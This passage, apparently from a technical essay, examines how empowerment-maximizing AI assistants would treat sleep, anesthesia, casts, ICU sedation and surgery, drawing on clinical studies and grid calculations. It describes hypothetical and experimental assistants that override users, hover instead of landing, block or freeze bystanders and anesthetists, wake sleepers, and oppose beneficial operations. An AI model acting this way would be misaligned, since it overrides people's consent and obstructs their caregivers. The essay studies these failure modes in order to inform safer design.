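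Du and colleagues set the weight of the bonus in that study to 0.001 after trying values from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Because a craft on the ground has hardly any places to go compared with one that is steady in the air, the copilot prevented the landing the player was attempting, even though landing also earned it a reward. Du and colleagues gave a goal inside a tunnel as another example of the same problem. The person has to give up control to get there, so an assistant that optimizes only for control will keep them out.

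Like the player, a patient on the way to an operation wants something she can reach only by passing through a state with a low empowerment score, and her behavior makes this fairly clear. The study suggests that an assistant may override clear commands in such a case, and that whether it does can depend on the weight given to empowerment. It also suggests that a small weight can be harmless or even useful, since the bonus roughly doubled the number of successful landings.

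There are three reasons to be careful about applying this to hospitals. The first is that a patient wakes up, whereas a landing ends the game. A copilot that hovers keeps collecting its bonus and one that lands collects no more, so looking further ahead would not give the copilot a reason to land. An assistant that looked far enough ahead could take the patient's waking into account. For a greedy robot with a five-step horizon the two cases are the same, because it stops counting before the patient wakes.

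The bonus also did not depend on whether the player could act. One simulated pilot never touched the controls, the closest the study came to an unconscious user. With that pilot, the craft landed in 9.7% of games when the copilot had the bonus, in 5.9% when it did not, and never without a copilot. The random courses of action did not reflect the pilot's inactivity, so the bonus included no loss for the copilot to resist. If a medical assistant used the same kind of estimate, the estimate would not fall when a patient was anesthetized.

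Du and colleagues found a good weight by trying many values and counting crashes, but a hospital couldn't tune an assistant by counting interrupted operations.

Zhao argues in an online comment that human empowerment can conflict with what people want, with suicide as the clearest case. Many people would want an assistant to resist a suicide. But over a short horizon, death and a night's sleep both reduce the empowerment score to zero, so the assistant has the same reason to resist either one. Reducing the weight on empowerment weakens that reason equally in both cases.

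### When a clinician is in the way

Other people are usually present when a robot assists a hospital patient. In *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) point out that earlier work on empowerment assumed one person and one assistant, although an assistive device may share a room with caregivers and relatives. Their fuller study, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measures what happens to the other people.

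Yang and colleagues generated 400 random layouts of walls and boxes on a five-by-five grid. Each contained a user, a bystander and an assistant that learned to help only the user. They scored both people with a three-step horizon. They said that the assistant had disempowered the bystander if the bystander's total score, discounted over time, was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. For comparison, they trained assistants that tried to infer the user's goal.

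| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered, assistant maximizes the user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered, assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts the assistant stayed on the square the bystander wanted to reach. In others it left the bystander shut in a corner, because letting them out did not help the user.

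If the patient is the user and the anesthetist is the bystander, the assistant has a reason to act against the anesthetist in particular, because she is about to bring the patient's score to zero. On the grid, the bystander's loss was a side effect of helping someone else. In one of the games that Salge and Polani describe, a companion that maximizes the player's empowerment kills enemies when it predicts that they will shoot the player dead. Such a companion would score an injection that removes all of the patient's control for longer than the horizon the same as a fatal arrow.

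Yang and colleagues attribute the low figure of 27% for the empowerment assistant that could freeze people to how it predicts behavior. The assistant already expects the bystander to move at random, so it gains little by freezing them. A robot that expected an anesthetist to act at random would likewise have little reason to resist. If injecting the drug were one of 20 equally likely actions, the expected loss would be only 0.30 bits. A robot that correctly predicted the injection would expect to lose all 5.93 bits. Improving the robot's predictions would therefore make it more likely to resist, so the 27% figure offers little reassurance.

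Another fix from the games changes the assistant's assumptions about what other people will do. A game companion stayed out of the line of fire to avoid the player's arrows until its programmers had it assume that the player would never reduce its empowerment to zero. A medical robot that assumed clinicians would never do this to a patient would stand aside, but only because it wrongly predicted that the anesthetist would not inject the drug. It would be equally unprepared for a clinician who meant harm.

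Yang and colleagues tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective with equal weight. They tested this on 110 further layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's score in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, and users reached their goals less often. The joint objective would do little for an anesthetist. If the robot freezes her for five steps, she loses about as much empowerment as the patient keeps, so the robot no longer has a reason to freeze her. But if it hides the syringe, she loses only one of her 62 options, or 0.02 bits, while the patient keeps 5.93 bits.

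### Counting only what the assistant changes

An assistant could ignore changes that would have happened without it. Research on side effects, the unwanted changes that an AI system makes while doing its job, has worked out this idea in some detail. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from an agent's reward according to how far the world has moved from a comparison state, which they call the baseline. Applied to a person's score, the penalty could be

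cost = the larger of 0 and Eₙ(baseline state) − Eₙ(actual state)

The baseline might be the world as it was when the agent started. It might be the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted, which is the inaction baseline. Or it might be the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action, which Krakovna and colleagues call the stepwise inaction baseline. For a person who starts out awake, the costs in bits are roughly these:

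| What happens | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person falls asleep naturally | 5.93 at every step | 0 | 0 |
| An anesthetist gives an anesthetic | 5.93 at every step | 0 | 0 |
| The assistant gives an anesthetic | 5.93 at every step | 5.93 at every step | 5.93 once |

Krakovna and colleagues tested the starting-state baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent's only task is to cross the room, which it can do just as quickly without touching the dish. With the starting-state baseline, penalties for lost possibilities made the agent take the dish off the belt, because it treated the customer's meal as damage. With either inaction baseline, it left the dish alone. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) makes the more general point that a starting-state baseline counts all natural dynamics as side effects.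 Falling asleep is a natural change of this kind, so an assistant with that baseline would treat it as damage and try to prevent it.

The inaction baseline solves that problem but can give the agent a reason to undo its own actions. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would have carried it to destruction. After collecting the reward, the agent put the vase back on the belt under several versions of the penalty, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. *Low impact agency* (2023) notes that an agent with this baseline should reverse its own earlier actions as far as it can, whatever harm the reversal does. An assistant that had given an anesthetic would continue to incur a penalty of 5.93 bits at every step, so it would have a reason to reverse the drug in the middle of the operation. The stepwise baseline penalizes the assistant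 only once, at the injection, so it has nothing to gain by waking the patient afterwards.

Under all of these baselines, an assistant that gives an anesthetic itself receives the full penalty of 5.93 and needs some other reward large enough to offset it. If the assistant only hands over the syringe, the penalty is zero when the anesthetist would have fetched another just as quickly, and the full 5.93 when the operation could not otherwise have gone ahead.

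The formula also works only because it ignores gains. If the assistant instead maximized the actual score minus the stepwise baseline, it would still wake the sleeper, because the baseline is the same whichever action it takes now and subtracting it doesn't change how the actions rank. An assistant that ignores gains has no reason to wake her, but it also has no reason to move a box that traps her, so it needs some other goal to be useful. Krakovna and colleagues also test penalties that count changes in both directions. Such a penalty would penalize waking a sleeper, but they note that it can hold an agent back from improving anything.

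Krakovna and colleagues themselves doubt that a baseline can fix the problems with empowerment. They write that maximizing it would encourage interference and that they do not see how to define a version that avoids this. They consider penalizing a fall in empowerment relative to a baseline, much as the formula above does, but object that this would miss swaps. For example, an agent that replaced the sushi with a vase might leave the score unchanged.

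Inaction also needs a definition, which is not obvious in intensive care. Suppose an assistant runs a pump that delivers a sedative. The assistant incurs a penalty for as long as sedation continues if doing nothing means that the pump stops, but no penalty if it means that the pump keeps running. Krakovna and colleagues raise a similar problem with a self-driving car on a winding road. The car crashes if it does nothing, so spilling the passenger's coffee incurs no penalty when compared with inaction.

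Slow-acting drugs are also a problem. A sleeping pill that takes an hour to work does not change a five-minute score when the assistant hands it over, and by the time the person feels drowsy, the drowsiness is part of the stepwise baseline. Krakovna and colleagues handle such delays by predicting what would follow from the current state and from the baseline state if the agent then did nothing, and comparing the two predictions. With that correction, the assistant is penalized for the pill when it hands it over.

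The baseline also affects how to read the bystander study, since Yang and colleagues compare their assistants with one that acts at random. A random assistant sometimes frees a trapped bystander by accident, so an assistant that leaves the bystander trapped counts as having disempowered them. Compared with having no assistant, it would not have disempowered them. Similarly, a robot that moved at random around a bedroom at night would wake people fairly often, so by that standard, letting someone sleep would count as disempowering them.

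A baseline of inaction can make an assistant too passive. *SafeLife 1.0* warns that the stepwise version may incline an agent to do nothing exactly when safety requires it to act. If a fire will reach a sleeper's bed whether or not the assistant is there, the assistant receives no penalty for ignoring it. These baselines separate what the assistant causes from what it does not, but they don't account for the person's consent. The assistant receives no penalty when a stranger poisons the patient, but it receives a penalty of 5.93 bits for giving her an anesthetic she asked for.

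## What people lose and regain in sleep, anesthesia, immobilization and surgery

The grid examples assumed that people regain all their abilities as soon as they wake up. Actual recoveries take longer, and some are incomplete. To judge whether an episode is worth going through, an assistant would need to know how long capacity stays low, how likely it is to return, what loss remains, and what happens to a person who refuses. The effect of refusing is the hardest to measure, because a study of people who all had an operation cannot show what would have happened to them without it.

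Episodes of incapacity are reversible to different degrees. A night's sleep restores capacity that a day awake has used up. A person in a cast loses some muscle while the bone heals. After long sedation in intensive care, some people still have trouble thinking clearly a year later.

### Going without sleep

Researchers can directly measure the harm of refusing sleep by keeping volunteers awake. Experts recommend seven to nine hours a night for adults, but about 35% of American adults say they usually get less than seven, according to *Caloric and Macronutrient Intake and Meal Timing Responses to Repeated Sleep Restriction*. People who sleep too little for years have higher rates of heart disease, diabetes and early death, but this does not prove that short sleep is the cause.

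The review *Dynamics of recovery sleep from chronic sleep restriction* describes an experiment by Banks and colleagues that simulated a working week of short sleep. Volunteers spent only four hours in bed on each of five nights, followed by one recovery night when different groups had between zero and ten hours in bed. The more they slept that night, the better they could stay awake afterwards and the more mental work they completed. Sustained attention, sleepiness and mood did not follow the same pattern, so a single long night does not restore everything at the same rate.

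In another experiment, volunteers went through three cycles, each with two three-hour nights followed by one ten-hour night. A vigilance test measured how quickly they responded to a signal that appeared at unpredictable moments. In the first cycle, their performance dropped significantly during the short nights and nearly returned to its starting level after the long one.

Milder sleep loss also impairs people. In *Observing changes in human functioning during induced sleep deficiency and recovery periods*, healthy adults slept 30% less than they needed for ten days while otherwise living normally. Their reaction times, accuracy, daily movement and brain activity all got worse. Age seems to affect how fast people recover. *Changes in sleep architecture during recurrent cycles of sleep restriction* reports that the pattern of sleep stages returned to normal in young adults after one or two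 eight-hour nights, but adolescents had not fully recovered after a weekend.

Given these effects, a robot that kept its user up at night would do more harm than good, even if capacity were all that mattered.

### Three hours of anesthesia

Surgery patients have a wound and an illness, and often receive several drugs, so it is hard to tell what the anesthetic does. In *Recovery of consciousness and cognition after general anesthesia in humans*, Mashour, Palanca and colleagues (2021) therefore studied healthy volunteers who were not having an operation. They kept 30 of them deeply unconscious for three hours with isoflurane, an inhaled anesthetic, at a dose suitable for surgery. Another 30 stayed awake for a similar time, reading or watching television. The average age was 27.

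Both groups took six computer tests beforehand and then repeated them every half hour for three hours. The comparison group mattered because people improve at such tests with practice, which could have hidden a lasting loss.

Mashour and colleagues counted a volunteer as conscious again once the volunteer had correctly followed two sets of spoken commands in a row to squeeze a hand. At that point, the volunteers were slower and less accurate on every test than before anesthesia. On five of the six tests, their speed had fallen by more than five standard deviations. A patient who squeezes a hand on request may therefore still be far from normal.

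Abstract reasoning was among the first abilities to return, although Mashour and colleagues had expected it to return last. Attention, reaction time and processing speed took longer. After three hours, the anesthetized group was about as accurate as the awake group on at least five of the six tests but still slower on four. The anesthetized group was slightly less active for two hours that evening, and after that the two groups' patterns of rest and activity were indistinguishable.

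For a healthy young adult, three hours of anesthesia means about six hours of reduced capacity and little detectable loss after that. Nobody tested the volunteers' thinking after the third hour of recovery, so the study does not show when their speed fully returned. Mashour and colleagues caution against applying the results to older or sicker patients.

A model with only two states, "asleep" and "awake," would overstate what a patient can do in the hours after she wakes. The gallbladder patient might soon understand a question about her treatment but still react slowly if she stumbled on the way to the bathroom.

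### A leg that cannot move

Researchers measure the effect of immobilization on healthy legs because a broken leg is already weak and painful. In *One Week of Single-Leg Immobilization Lowers Muscle Connective Protein Synthesis Rates*, healthy young adults had one leg immobilized for a week. The heaviest weight they could lift with that leg fell from 56.7 kg to 49.5 kg, a loss of 13%. Two weeks of normal walking brought it back up to 52.9 kg, recovering about half of the loss.

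People lose more when they are immobilized for longer. In *Differential alternative splicing in skeletal muscle after 14 days immobilization-induced atrophy*, 21 young men wore a knee brace for two weeks. The weight they could leg press fell by 16%, from 130.4 kg to 108.9 kg. The cross-section of their main thigh muscles shrank by only 9%, so strength can evidently fall faster than muscle size.

The review *The time course of disuse muscle atrophy of the lower limb* combines studies of the quadriceps, the large muscle at the front of the thigh. The muscle had lost 5% of its volume after one week, about 6% after two, 9% after four and 12% after six, so the loss was fastest at the beginning. Most of the volunteers were on bed rest and the others had one leg suspended off the ground, so these figures are only a rough guide to six weeks in a cast. At the rate of loss between weeks four and six,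 an assistant that removed a cast one week early would preserve about 1.5% of the muscle's original volume but put the healing bone at risk.

Studies disagree about how quickly strength returns:

- *Creatine Loading Does Not Preserve Muscle Mass or Strength During Leg Immobilization* found no improvement in the week after a week of immobilization.
- *Fortetropin supplementation prevents the rise in circulating myostatin* found that young men who had spent two weeks immobilized largely regained their strength after two weeks of normal activity, although their muscles were still smaller.
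- In an experiment by Suetta and colleagues, which *Relative Neuroadaptive Effect of Resistance Training along the Descending Neuroaxis* describes, both young and older men regained their strength after two weeks of immobilization and four weeks of strength training. The older men regained less muscle.

The results may differ partly because of how long the researchers waited and whether the volunteers trained. If training matters this much, an assistant could improve the chance of a full recovery by helping with exercises once the cast is off.

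Because the volunteers had healthy legs, these studies show the harm of immobilization but not its benefit to a patient. Someone who refused a cast for a broken leg would probably lose muscle anyway from not using the leg, and the bone might heal crookedly or not at all.

A five-step empowerment score would not reflect the weakness that remains after a cast, because a man who can push 109 kg instead of 130 kg can still walk to every cell on the grid.

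### Sedation in intensive care

Patients who need a ventilator, a machine that breathes for them through a tube in the windpipe, usually need sedation to tolerate it. *Dexmedetomidine- or Clonidine-Based Sedation Compared With Propofol in Critically Ill Patients* (Walsh, Parker and colleagues, 2025) compared three sedatives in 1,404 patients in the United Kingdom. The median time from joining the trial until patients could manage without the tube was 136 to 162 hours (about six to seven days), with no clear difference between the drugs. Within 180 days, 29% to 30% of each group had died.

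Three in ten critically ill patients who are sedated die, so the return of capacity is far less certain than after a planned anesthetic. But these patients were critically ill before sedation, and an assistant that knew only the death rate might wrongly blame the sedative.

Survivors often have lasting problems. *Postoperative Delirium After Cardiac Surgery* cites a large study, BRAIN-ICU, in which about a third of patients scored like people with a moderate traumatic brain injury on cognitive tests a year later, and about a quarter scored like people with mild Alzheimer's disease.

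It is unclear how much of this damage comes from sedation. *Association of medication-induced deep sedation and emotional distress during mechanical ventilation* (2026) examined the records of 10,204 patients in and around the Bronx who had lived independently before going into hospital. Of these, 62% died in hospital or went on to a long-term nursing facility. The risk of either outcome was 18% higher for patients who were deeply sedated for a large part of their first week than for those who were never deeply sedated. Lack of movement accounted for about a third of the difference.

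A 2026 meta-analysis, *The impact of sedation depth on the occurrence of delirium and prognosis*, also found more deaths among deeply sedated patients, as well as more delirium, or sudden confusion. But according to the paper, these patients may have done worse because they were sicker to begin with.

Randomized trials deal with that problem by assigning treatment by chance. *Efficacy and safety of a paired sedation and ventilator weaning protocol* (2008) assigned 336 patients either to usual sedation or to a daily pause in sedation followed by a test of whether they could breathe unaided. According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where the senior author worked, the daily pause and test gave patients three more days off the ventilator and raised one-year survival by 14 percentage points.

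Later evidence is less encouraging. *Effect of level of sedation on outcomes in critically ill adult patients* pooled 15 trials with 4,352 patients and found that 33.9% died with lighter sedation and 34.3% with deeper sedation. This is better evidence than one trial of 336 people, and it gives little reason to expect lighter sedation alone to save many lives.

*Nonsedation or Light Sedation in Critically Ill, Mechanically Ventilated Patients* (Olsen, Nedergaard and colleagues, 2020) came close to testing outright refusal of sedation. The trial assigned patients to either no sedation or light sedation with a daily pause, and analyzed 700 of them. After 90 days, 42.4% of the no-sedation group had died, against 37.0% of the light-sedation group. Chance could explain the difference, but the trial could not rule out an increase of as much as 12 percentage points. The no-sedation group had only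 slightly more time free from coma or delirium, a median of 27 days against 26. Fewer patients in that group had major blood clots (one against ten).

Too little sedation can also harm patients. *Dexmedetomidine vs. propofol for sedation in mechanically ventilated ICU patients* lists stress, breathing out of step with the ventilator, and patients pulling out their own tubes. A robot that gradually lowered the dose to raise a patient's empowerment score might follow good practice at first, since lighter sedation seems no more dangerous than deep sedation. But it would have no reason to stop when the patient began to struggle against the ventilator.

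### Older patients after surgery

Older patients recover less predictably than the young volunteers who had only an anesthetic. Many become delirious one to three days after surgery. *Making pre-screening for Alzheimer's disease (AD) and Postoperative delirium* reports a rate of 15% to 25% after elective surgery and around 50% in frail or high-risk patients. Most early cognitive problems seem to pass. After heart surgery, reported rates of cognitive dysfunction fall from about 41% at discharge to about 11% three months later.

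*Highlights From the Successful Aging After Elective Surgery (SAGES) I Study* (Vasunilashorn, 2025) describes the longest-running study of what happens next. SAGES enrolled 560 people aged 70 or over who had no dementia and were about to have major surgery other than heart surgery. *Cognitive Trajectories After Postoperative Delirium* (Kunicki, Hshieh and colleagues, 2025) summarizes six years of results from repeated tests of attention, memory, language and planning. On average, scores were lower a month after surgery and above their original level at two months. After a period of little change that lasted until the third year, they declined gradually. The decline was 40% faster in patients who had been delirious after surgery.

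An assistant that checked these patients at two months would, on average, record a full recovery. The lasting difference appears only later, as a faster decline, so a measure that ended once capacity returned would miss it.

Delirium may not cause that decline, however. The review *Perioperative neurocognitive disorders in older patients* notes that SAGES was observational and that other researchers found only a weak link between delirium and cognitive problems at two and six months. *Long-Term Cognitive and Functional Outcomes Following Postoperative Delirium and Liberal Fluid Fasting* followed up 89 older patients a year after surgery and found no significant effect of delirium on thinking or everyday functioning. Patients who already had a neurodegenerative disease did clearly worse. A study this small could easily have missed a moderate effect, but delirium might partly be a sign of a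 brain already in decline. If so, refusing the operation would not prevent all of the later loss.

All the SAGES patients had surgery, so the results do not show what they would have lost by refusing it. That depends on the disease. Someone who puts off a hip replacement may have more pain and walk less, while someone who refuses to have a tumor removed may die.

### The five conditions compared

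Most of these figures are group averages, so they reveal little about one person's chance of a full recovery. If a group has regained half of its lost strength, every member may have regained half, or half the members may have recovered completely and the rest not at all. A recovery-aware measure would treat these two cases differently because it scores a present state by how soon, how surely and how fully capacity will return.

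| Condition | How long capacity is reduced | Chance of return | Loss that may remain | Cost of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | About 7–9 hours a night | Nearly certain | None from normal sleep | Worse attention and mood within days; one long night may not fully reverse it |
| General anesthesia in healthy young adults | 3 hours unconscious, then about 3 hours of impaired thinking | Very high; no adverse events among the 30 volunteers | Slower on four of six tests after 3 hours; no later tests | The operation cannot go ahead, or the patient is awake for it |
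| Leg immobilization | Often several weeks, plus weeks of rebuilding strength | Good, especially with training | Smaller muscles, particularly in older people | The bone may heal badly; the leg weakens anyway |
| Sedation in intensive care | Days, often about a week on a ventilator | About 70% alive after 180 days; illness strongly affects this | Serious cognitive problems in about a third at one year; sedation's share is unclear | Distress and dislodged tubes; effect on deaths uncertain |
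| Major surgery at 70 or over | About two months until average test scores recover | Good on average; worse after delirium | 40% faster decline after delirium; cause unclear | The disease goes untreated; the harm depends on the disease |

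## Longer horizons and totals over time

Salge and Polani acknowledge that their robot's horizon would have to grow "massively" before the robot could accept short-term losses for long-term gains. They compare such cases to laws, such as environmental rules, that restrict what people may do now to prevent damage later. The formula can use a long horizon, but they conclude that the measure best suits encounters with immediate consequences.

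A designer who wants the robot to take the future into account can lengthen the horizon of each score. Alternatively, the designer can keep the horizon short and add up the scores from many moments, which gives a trajectory-level measure. Both changes make some operations acceptable to the robot, but neither handles sleep well. (The figures below for sleep, naps and surgery are illustrations and do not come from published experiments. They use the no-effect reading, on which a sleeper's commands do nothing.)

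### A longer horizon on the grid

Suppose a woman on the grid will sleep for eight steps and can then move normally. With a horizon of n steps, she has n − 8 steps in which to move.

| Horizon | Score if awake | Score with eight steps of sleep ahead | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.93 | 0 | 5.93 |
| 8 | 7.18 | 0 | 7.18 |
| 10 | 7.79 | 3.70 | 4.09 |
| 20 | 9.72 | 8.29 | 1.43 |
| 100 | 14.30 | 14.06 | 0.24 |
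| 1,000 | 20.93 | 20.91 | 0.02 |

Lengthening the horizon from five steps to eight increases the loss, because a person who is awake can reach more places while the sleeper still can't go anywhere. The loss shrinks only once the horizon extends past waking. At 100 steps, the woman could reach 20,201 places if she stayed awake and 17,113 if she slept first, a difference of 0.24 bits.

Other aims can outweigh a loss that small. At a horizon of 100, the assistant that earns 3 points for following a clinician's instruction would resist this sleep only if its penalty exceeded about 12.5 points per bit of lost empowerment, compared with 0.51 at a horizon of five.

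The loss never quite reaches zero, though, so a greedy robot with no other aim would still wake her. The grid model doesn't include any benefit from sleep, so none appears at any horizon.

Suppose now that the woman is tired and needs two steps to cover one cell until she has slept. If the robot keeps her awake for all 100 steps, she can make 50 moves and scores 12.32 bits. If she first sleeps for 8 steps, she can make 92 moves and scores 14.06 bits, a gain of 1.75 bits. With a horizon shorter than 16 steps, sleep would still lower her score, so in this model the horizon has to be more than twice as long as the sleep for sleep to raise it.

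Even this robot has little reason to send her to bed. A tired woman who is free to sleep already scores 14.06 bits while awake, because she could sleep and then make her 92 moves. Starting her sleep now instead of one step later gains only 0.03 bits. A greedy robot would keep her up another step for anything that raised her score by more than that. The same could be true at the next step, so the robot might keep postponing her sleep even while it values her chance to sleep.

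### The cost of looking far ahead

A horizon must be very long to cover real episodes. With one-minute steps, a night's sleep takes 480 steps and six weeks in a cast takes 60,480. Even on the grid, there are about 8 × 10⁶⁹ possible sequences of 100 actions. On an empty grid, a program can count cells instead of listing the sequences, but that shortcut doesn't work in a house full of people and objects.

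Salge and Polani say that computing time rises dramatically with the horizon, and they describe several ways to reduce it. A program can keep only the most useful short sequences and build longer ones from them. It can score a random sample of sequences, which works well only when outcomes are certain and the possible states do not spread out too much. It can also train a neural network to estimate the answer. They expect further progress, but for long-term effects they also call for methods that work at several time scales. Making each step longer would not be enough, because a robot that planned in steps of a day could not catch someone who was falling.

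Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) object in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that n-step empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of n. In their example, the score depends on whether n is odd or even, so it does not converge as n grows.

Human sleep could produce the same effect. Suppose a step lasts an hour and a woman always sleeps from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., perceiving nothing. With a 12-hour horizon, her score at noon depends on what she will perceive at midnight, so it is zero. Her score at midnight depends on what she will perceive at noon, after five hours awake, so it is 5.93 bits. The measure therefore rates her as more capable when she is asleep at midnight than when she is awake at noon. A 24-hour horizon would reverse this order, and a 36-hour horizon would restore it.

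Turner and colleagues also point out that the score ignores control over what happens along the way. They suggest a modified version might measure control over the whole course of events. On the grid, a person who can see where she is at every step can produce 3,125 different courses in five steps, for a score of 11.61 bits. Each step of sleep then lowers the score by 2.32 bits, so eight steps lower it by 18.6 bits whether the horizon is 20 steps or 1,000. With this version, a longer horizon reduces the loss only as a share of the total.

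### A helper that blocked the corridor

The other approach is to add up scores over time:

total = E(s₀) + γE(s₁) + γ²E(s₂) + …

Here E(sₜ) is the momentary score at step t, and γ is the discount factor. Each score keeps its own horizon, which the designer sets separately from γ.

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques tested a total of this kind in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021). Their helper maximizes the discounted sum of another agent's "choice", which they measure by how many places that agent can reach or how varied its next positions are. Choice depends on how the agent actually behaves, so it is closer to effective empowerment than to the original measure.

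Franzmeyer and colleagues first trained an agent, the leader, to fetch an apple on a small grid, and then trained a helper that did not know about the apple. In one layout, the apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor, and the leader could get it without help. They tested horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps and discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7. At the higher discount factor, a helper with a short horizon stood in the entrance and blocked the leader, because the corridor offered little choice, while one with a long horizon kept out of the way.

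The corridor is a fair stand-in for temporary incapacity because the leader gives up options for a while and can then come back out. Raising the discount factor did not help while each score had a short horizon, presumably because the helper was only counting more of the low scores inside the corridor. With a 12-step horizon, which covers the whole of this small grid, each score could include the places the leader might go after leaving.

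Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested the method of Du and colleagues, whose copilot refused to land, and found that a longer horizon made it worse. The helper left the corridor open at horizons of 1 and 2 but blocked it at every horizon from 3 to 12. In a second layout, where the helper had to hold a door open, it succeeded only at horizons from 2 to 5, so only a horizon of 2 worked in both layouts. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the method's approximation causes these failures by mixing the helper's own empowerment with the leader's. If so, the result is weak evidence about exact empowerment, but a hospital robot would have to use an approximation too.

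Franzmeyer and colleagues went back to a one-step horizon in their larger environments because longer horizons took too much computation. Their helpers still did well, but those tasks involved collecting apples together and escaping from pursuers, and neither required the leader to accept a long loss of choice.

### How much sleep would a total allow?

If the assistant adds up scores over a whole day, it has a reason to let people sleep. The hours asleep add nothing to the total, but they can raise the scores of the hours awake. Suppose that after s hours of sleep a person's momentary score for the rest of the day is

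10(1 − e^(−s/2))

The first hours of sleep help a great deal and later ones help less. The person is awake for 24 − s hours, so the daily total is

(24 − s) × 10(1 − e^(−s/2))

| Hours of sleep | Score while awake | Daily total (bits × hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.32 | 139.1 |
| 4 | 8.65 | 172.9 |
| 4.7 | 9.05 | 174.6 |
| 6 | 9.50 | 171.0 |
| 8 | 9.82 | 157.1 |

The total peaks at about 4.7 hours of sleep. At that point, more sleep would raise the waking score at a rate of about 0.47 bits for each extra hour slept. Over the remaining 19.3 hours, that adds up to about 9 bits, the same as an hour awake is worth. Sleeping longer lowers the total, so the assistant would wake the sleeper at about 4.7 hours.

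The figure of 4.7 depends on an invented curve. If sleep helped more slowly, with s/4 in place of s/2, the peak would move to 6.7 hours. Adding up the score over several weeks would probably allow more sleep too, because experiments with short nights show that the harm builds up. But an exhausted person can usually still walk five steps in any direction, so a short-horizon score may stay near its maximum. In that case, the assistant gains almost nothing by letting them sleep before they are about to collapse.

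Whatever the curve, sleep counts in the sum only as a means to higher scores later. If a stimulant kept the waking score just as high, the assistant would prefer the stimulant. The assistant would never let someone sleep in simply because they enjoyed it.

Naps work the same way. Someone with a score of 9 loses about 3 bits × hours during a 20-minute nap. With six hours left before bedtime, the nap has to raise their score by half a bit to make up the loss. With one hour left, it has to raise the score by 3 bits. The assistant would therefore tend to allow naps after lunch and interrupt them in the evening, and it would always interrupt a nap that was pleasant but didn't raise the score afterward.

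Suppose a patient scores 8 bits on an average day before elective surgery. The operation reduces her score to zero for one day and to 5 bits for the next 14 days, after which she scores 8.5. She loses 50 bit-days in total and then gains half a bit each day, so she makes up the loss 100 days after she recovers.

The discount factor can still reverse this. If each day counts for 99% as much as the day before, the loss is worth 47.0 and all the later gains only 43.0, so the assistant opposes the operation. At 99.9%, the loss is worth about 50 and the gains about 493. An assistant with the 99% discount factor might try to prevent a hip replacement that would help the patient walk for the next 20 years.

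An operation that adds no capacity never makes up for the temporary loss of capacity it causes, whatever the discount factor. Cosmetic surgery usually falls into this group. So does an operation that relieves pain, unless the pain had been limiting what the patient could do.

### Three ways of adding

A plain sum is not the only possible total. Heitzig and Potham set out eight conditions that a total of power over time should meet and prove that only three kinds of formula meet them all. Leaving out a constant factor, with P for the power at each moment and t for the number of steps until then, they are:

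- plain: the sum of γᵗP
- peak-favoring: log₂ of the sum of γᵗ2^(−ηP), with η below zero
- unevenness-averse: −log₂ of the sum of γᵗ2^(−ηP), with η above zero

Heitzig and Potham choose the unevenness-averse formula because they want a robot to smooth out differences in power over time. A larger η gives a smoother result. This makes sense if the main worry is that an AI will take power away from people, because a long period of helplessness counts heavily no matter what follows it.

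Their P reflects the goals a person can attain now or later, so someone who is asleep can keep much of it. Putting momentary scores into their formulas would produce a different measure. They do not propose this, but a designer could easily build it by combining two published ideas.

The table below does this with η at 1 or −1 and no discounting. Heitzig and Potham require a discount factor below 1, but one very close to 1 gives nearly the same figures. The ordinary day has 16 waking hours at 10 bits and eight hours asleep at zero. On the sleepless day, the person is awake for all 24 hours at 2 bits, so tired that they can do only four different things. The last column uses the sleep curve from the earlier example. The plain row gives an average per hour, which ranks the two days in the same order as a sum would.

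| Total | Ordinary day | Sleepless day | Sleep the assistant would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 6.67 | 2 | 4.7 hours |
| Unevenness-averse | −3.00 | −2.58 | 1.5 hours |
| Peak-favoring | 14.00 | 6.58 | 8.0 hours |

The unevenness-averse total ranks the sleepless day higher. Inside the logarithm, each hour at zero adds 1, while each hour at 10 bits adds less than a thousandth, so the eight hours of sleep determine almost the whole result. Even if the person had unlimited power while awake, the ordinary day would score no higher than −3. A sleepless day with only three distinguishable results to choose from each hour would still narrowly beat the ordinary day with 10 bits per waking hour.

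The peak-favoring total gives eight hours, which seems sensible, but only because of the curve. It would also rank the ordinary day below one with 23 hours unconscious and one hour at 15 bits. People worried about disempowerment would not want an assistant to make that trade.

Two of Heitzig and Potham's conditions affect how sleep is treated, whichever formula a designer picks. The first requires the total to depend only on the power at each moment. With momentary scores, an hour of chosen sleep counts the same as an hour tied up in a dark room if both score zero. The second requires the total to rise when power moves to an earlier moment. All else being equal, the assistant would prefer the person to sleep tomorrow rather than today, and tomorrow it would again prefer to delay sleep by a day.

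### Unlimited patience

If discounting makes an assistant oppose useful operations, a designer might push the discount factor toward 1, so that the distant future counts almost as much as the present. Turner and colleagues study what happens in this limit, using a formal measure of power as the ability to achieve many different goals. They represent a goal as a set of rewards, one for each state of the world, and define power as

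POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average over goals of (V(s, γ) − R(s))

V is the largest discounted total reward an agent could collect for a goal, starting from state s. The formula subtracts R, the reward for state s itself, because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step.

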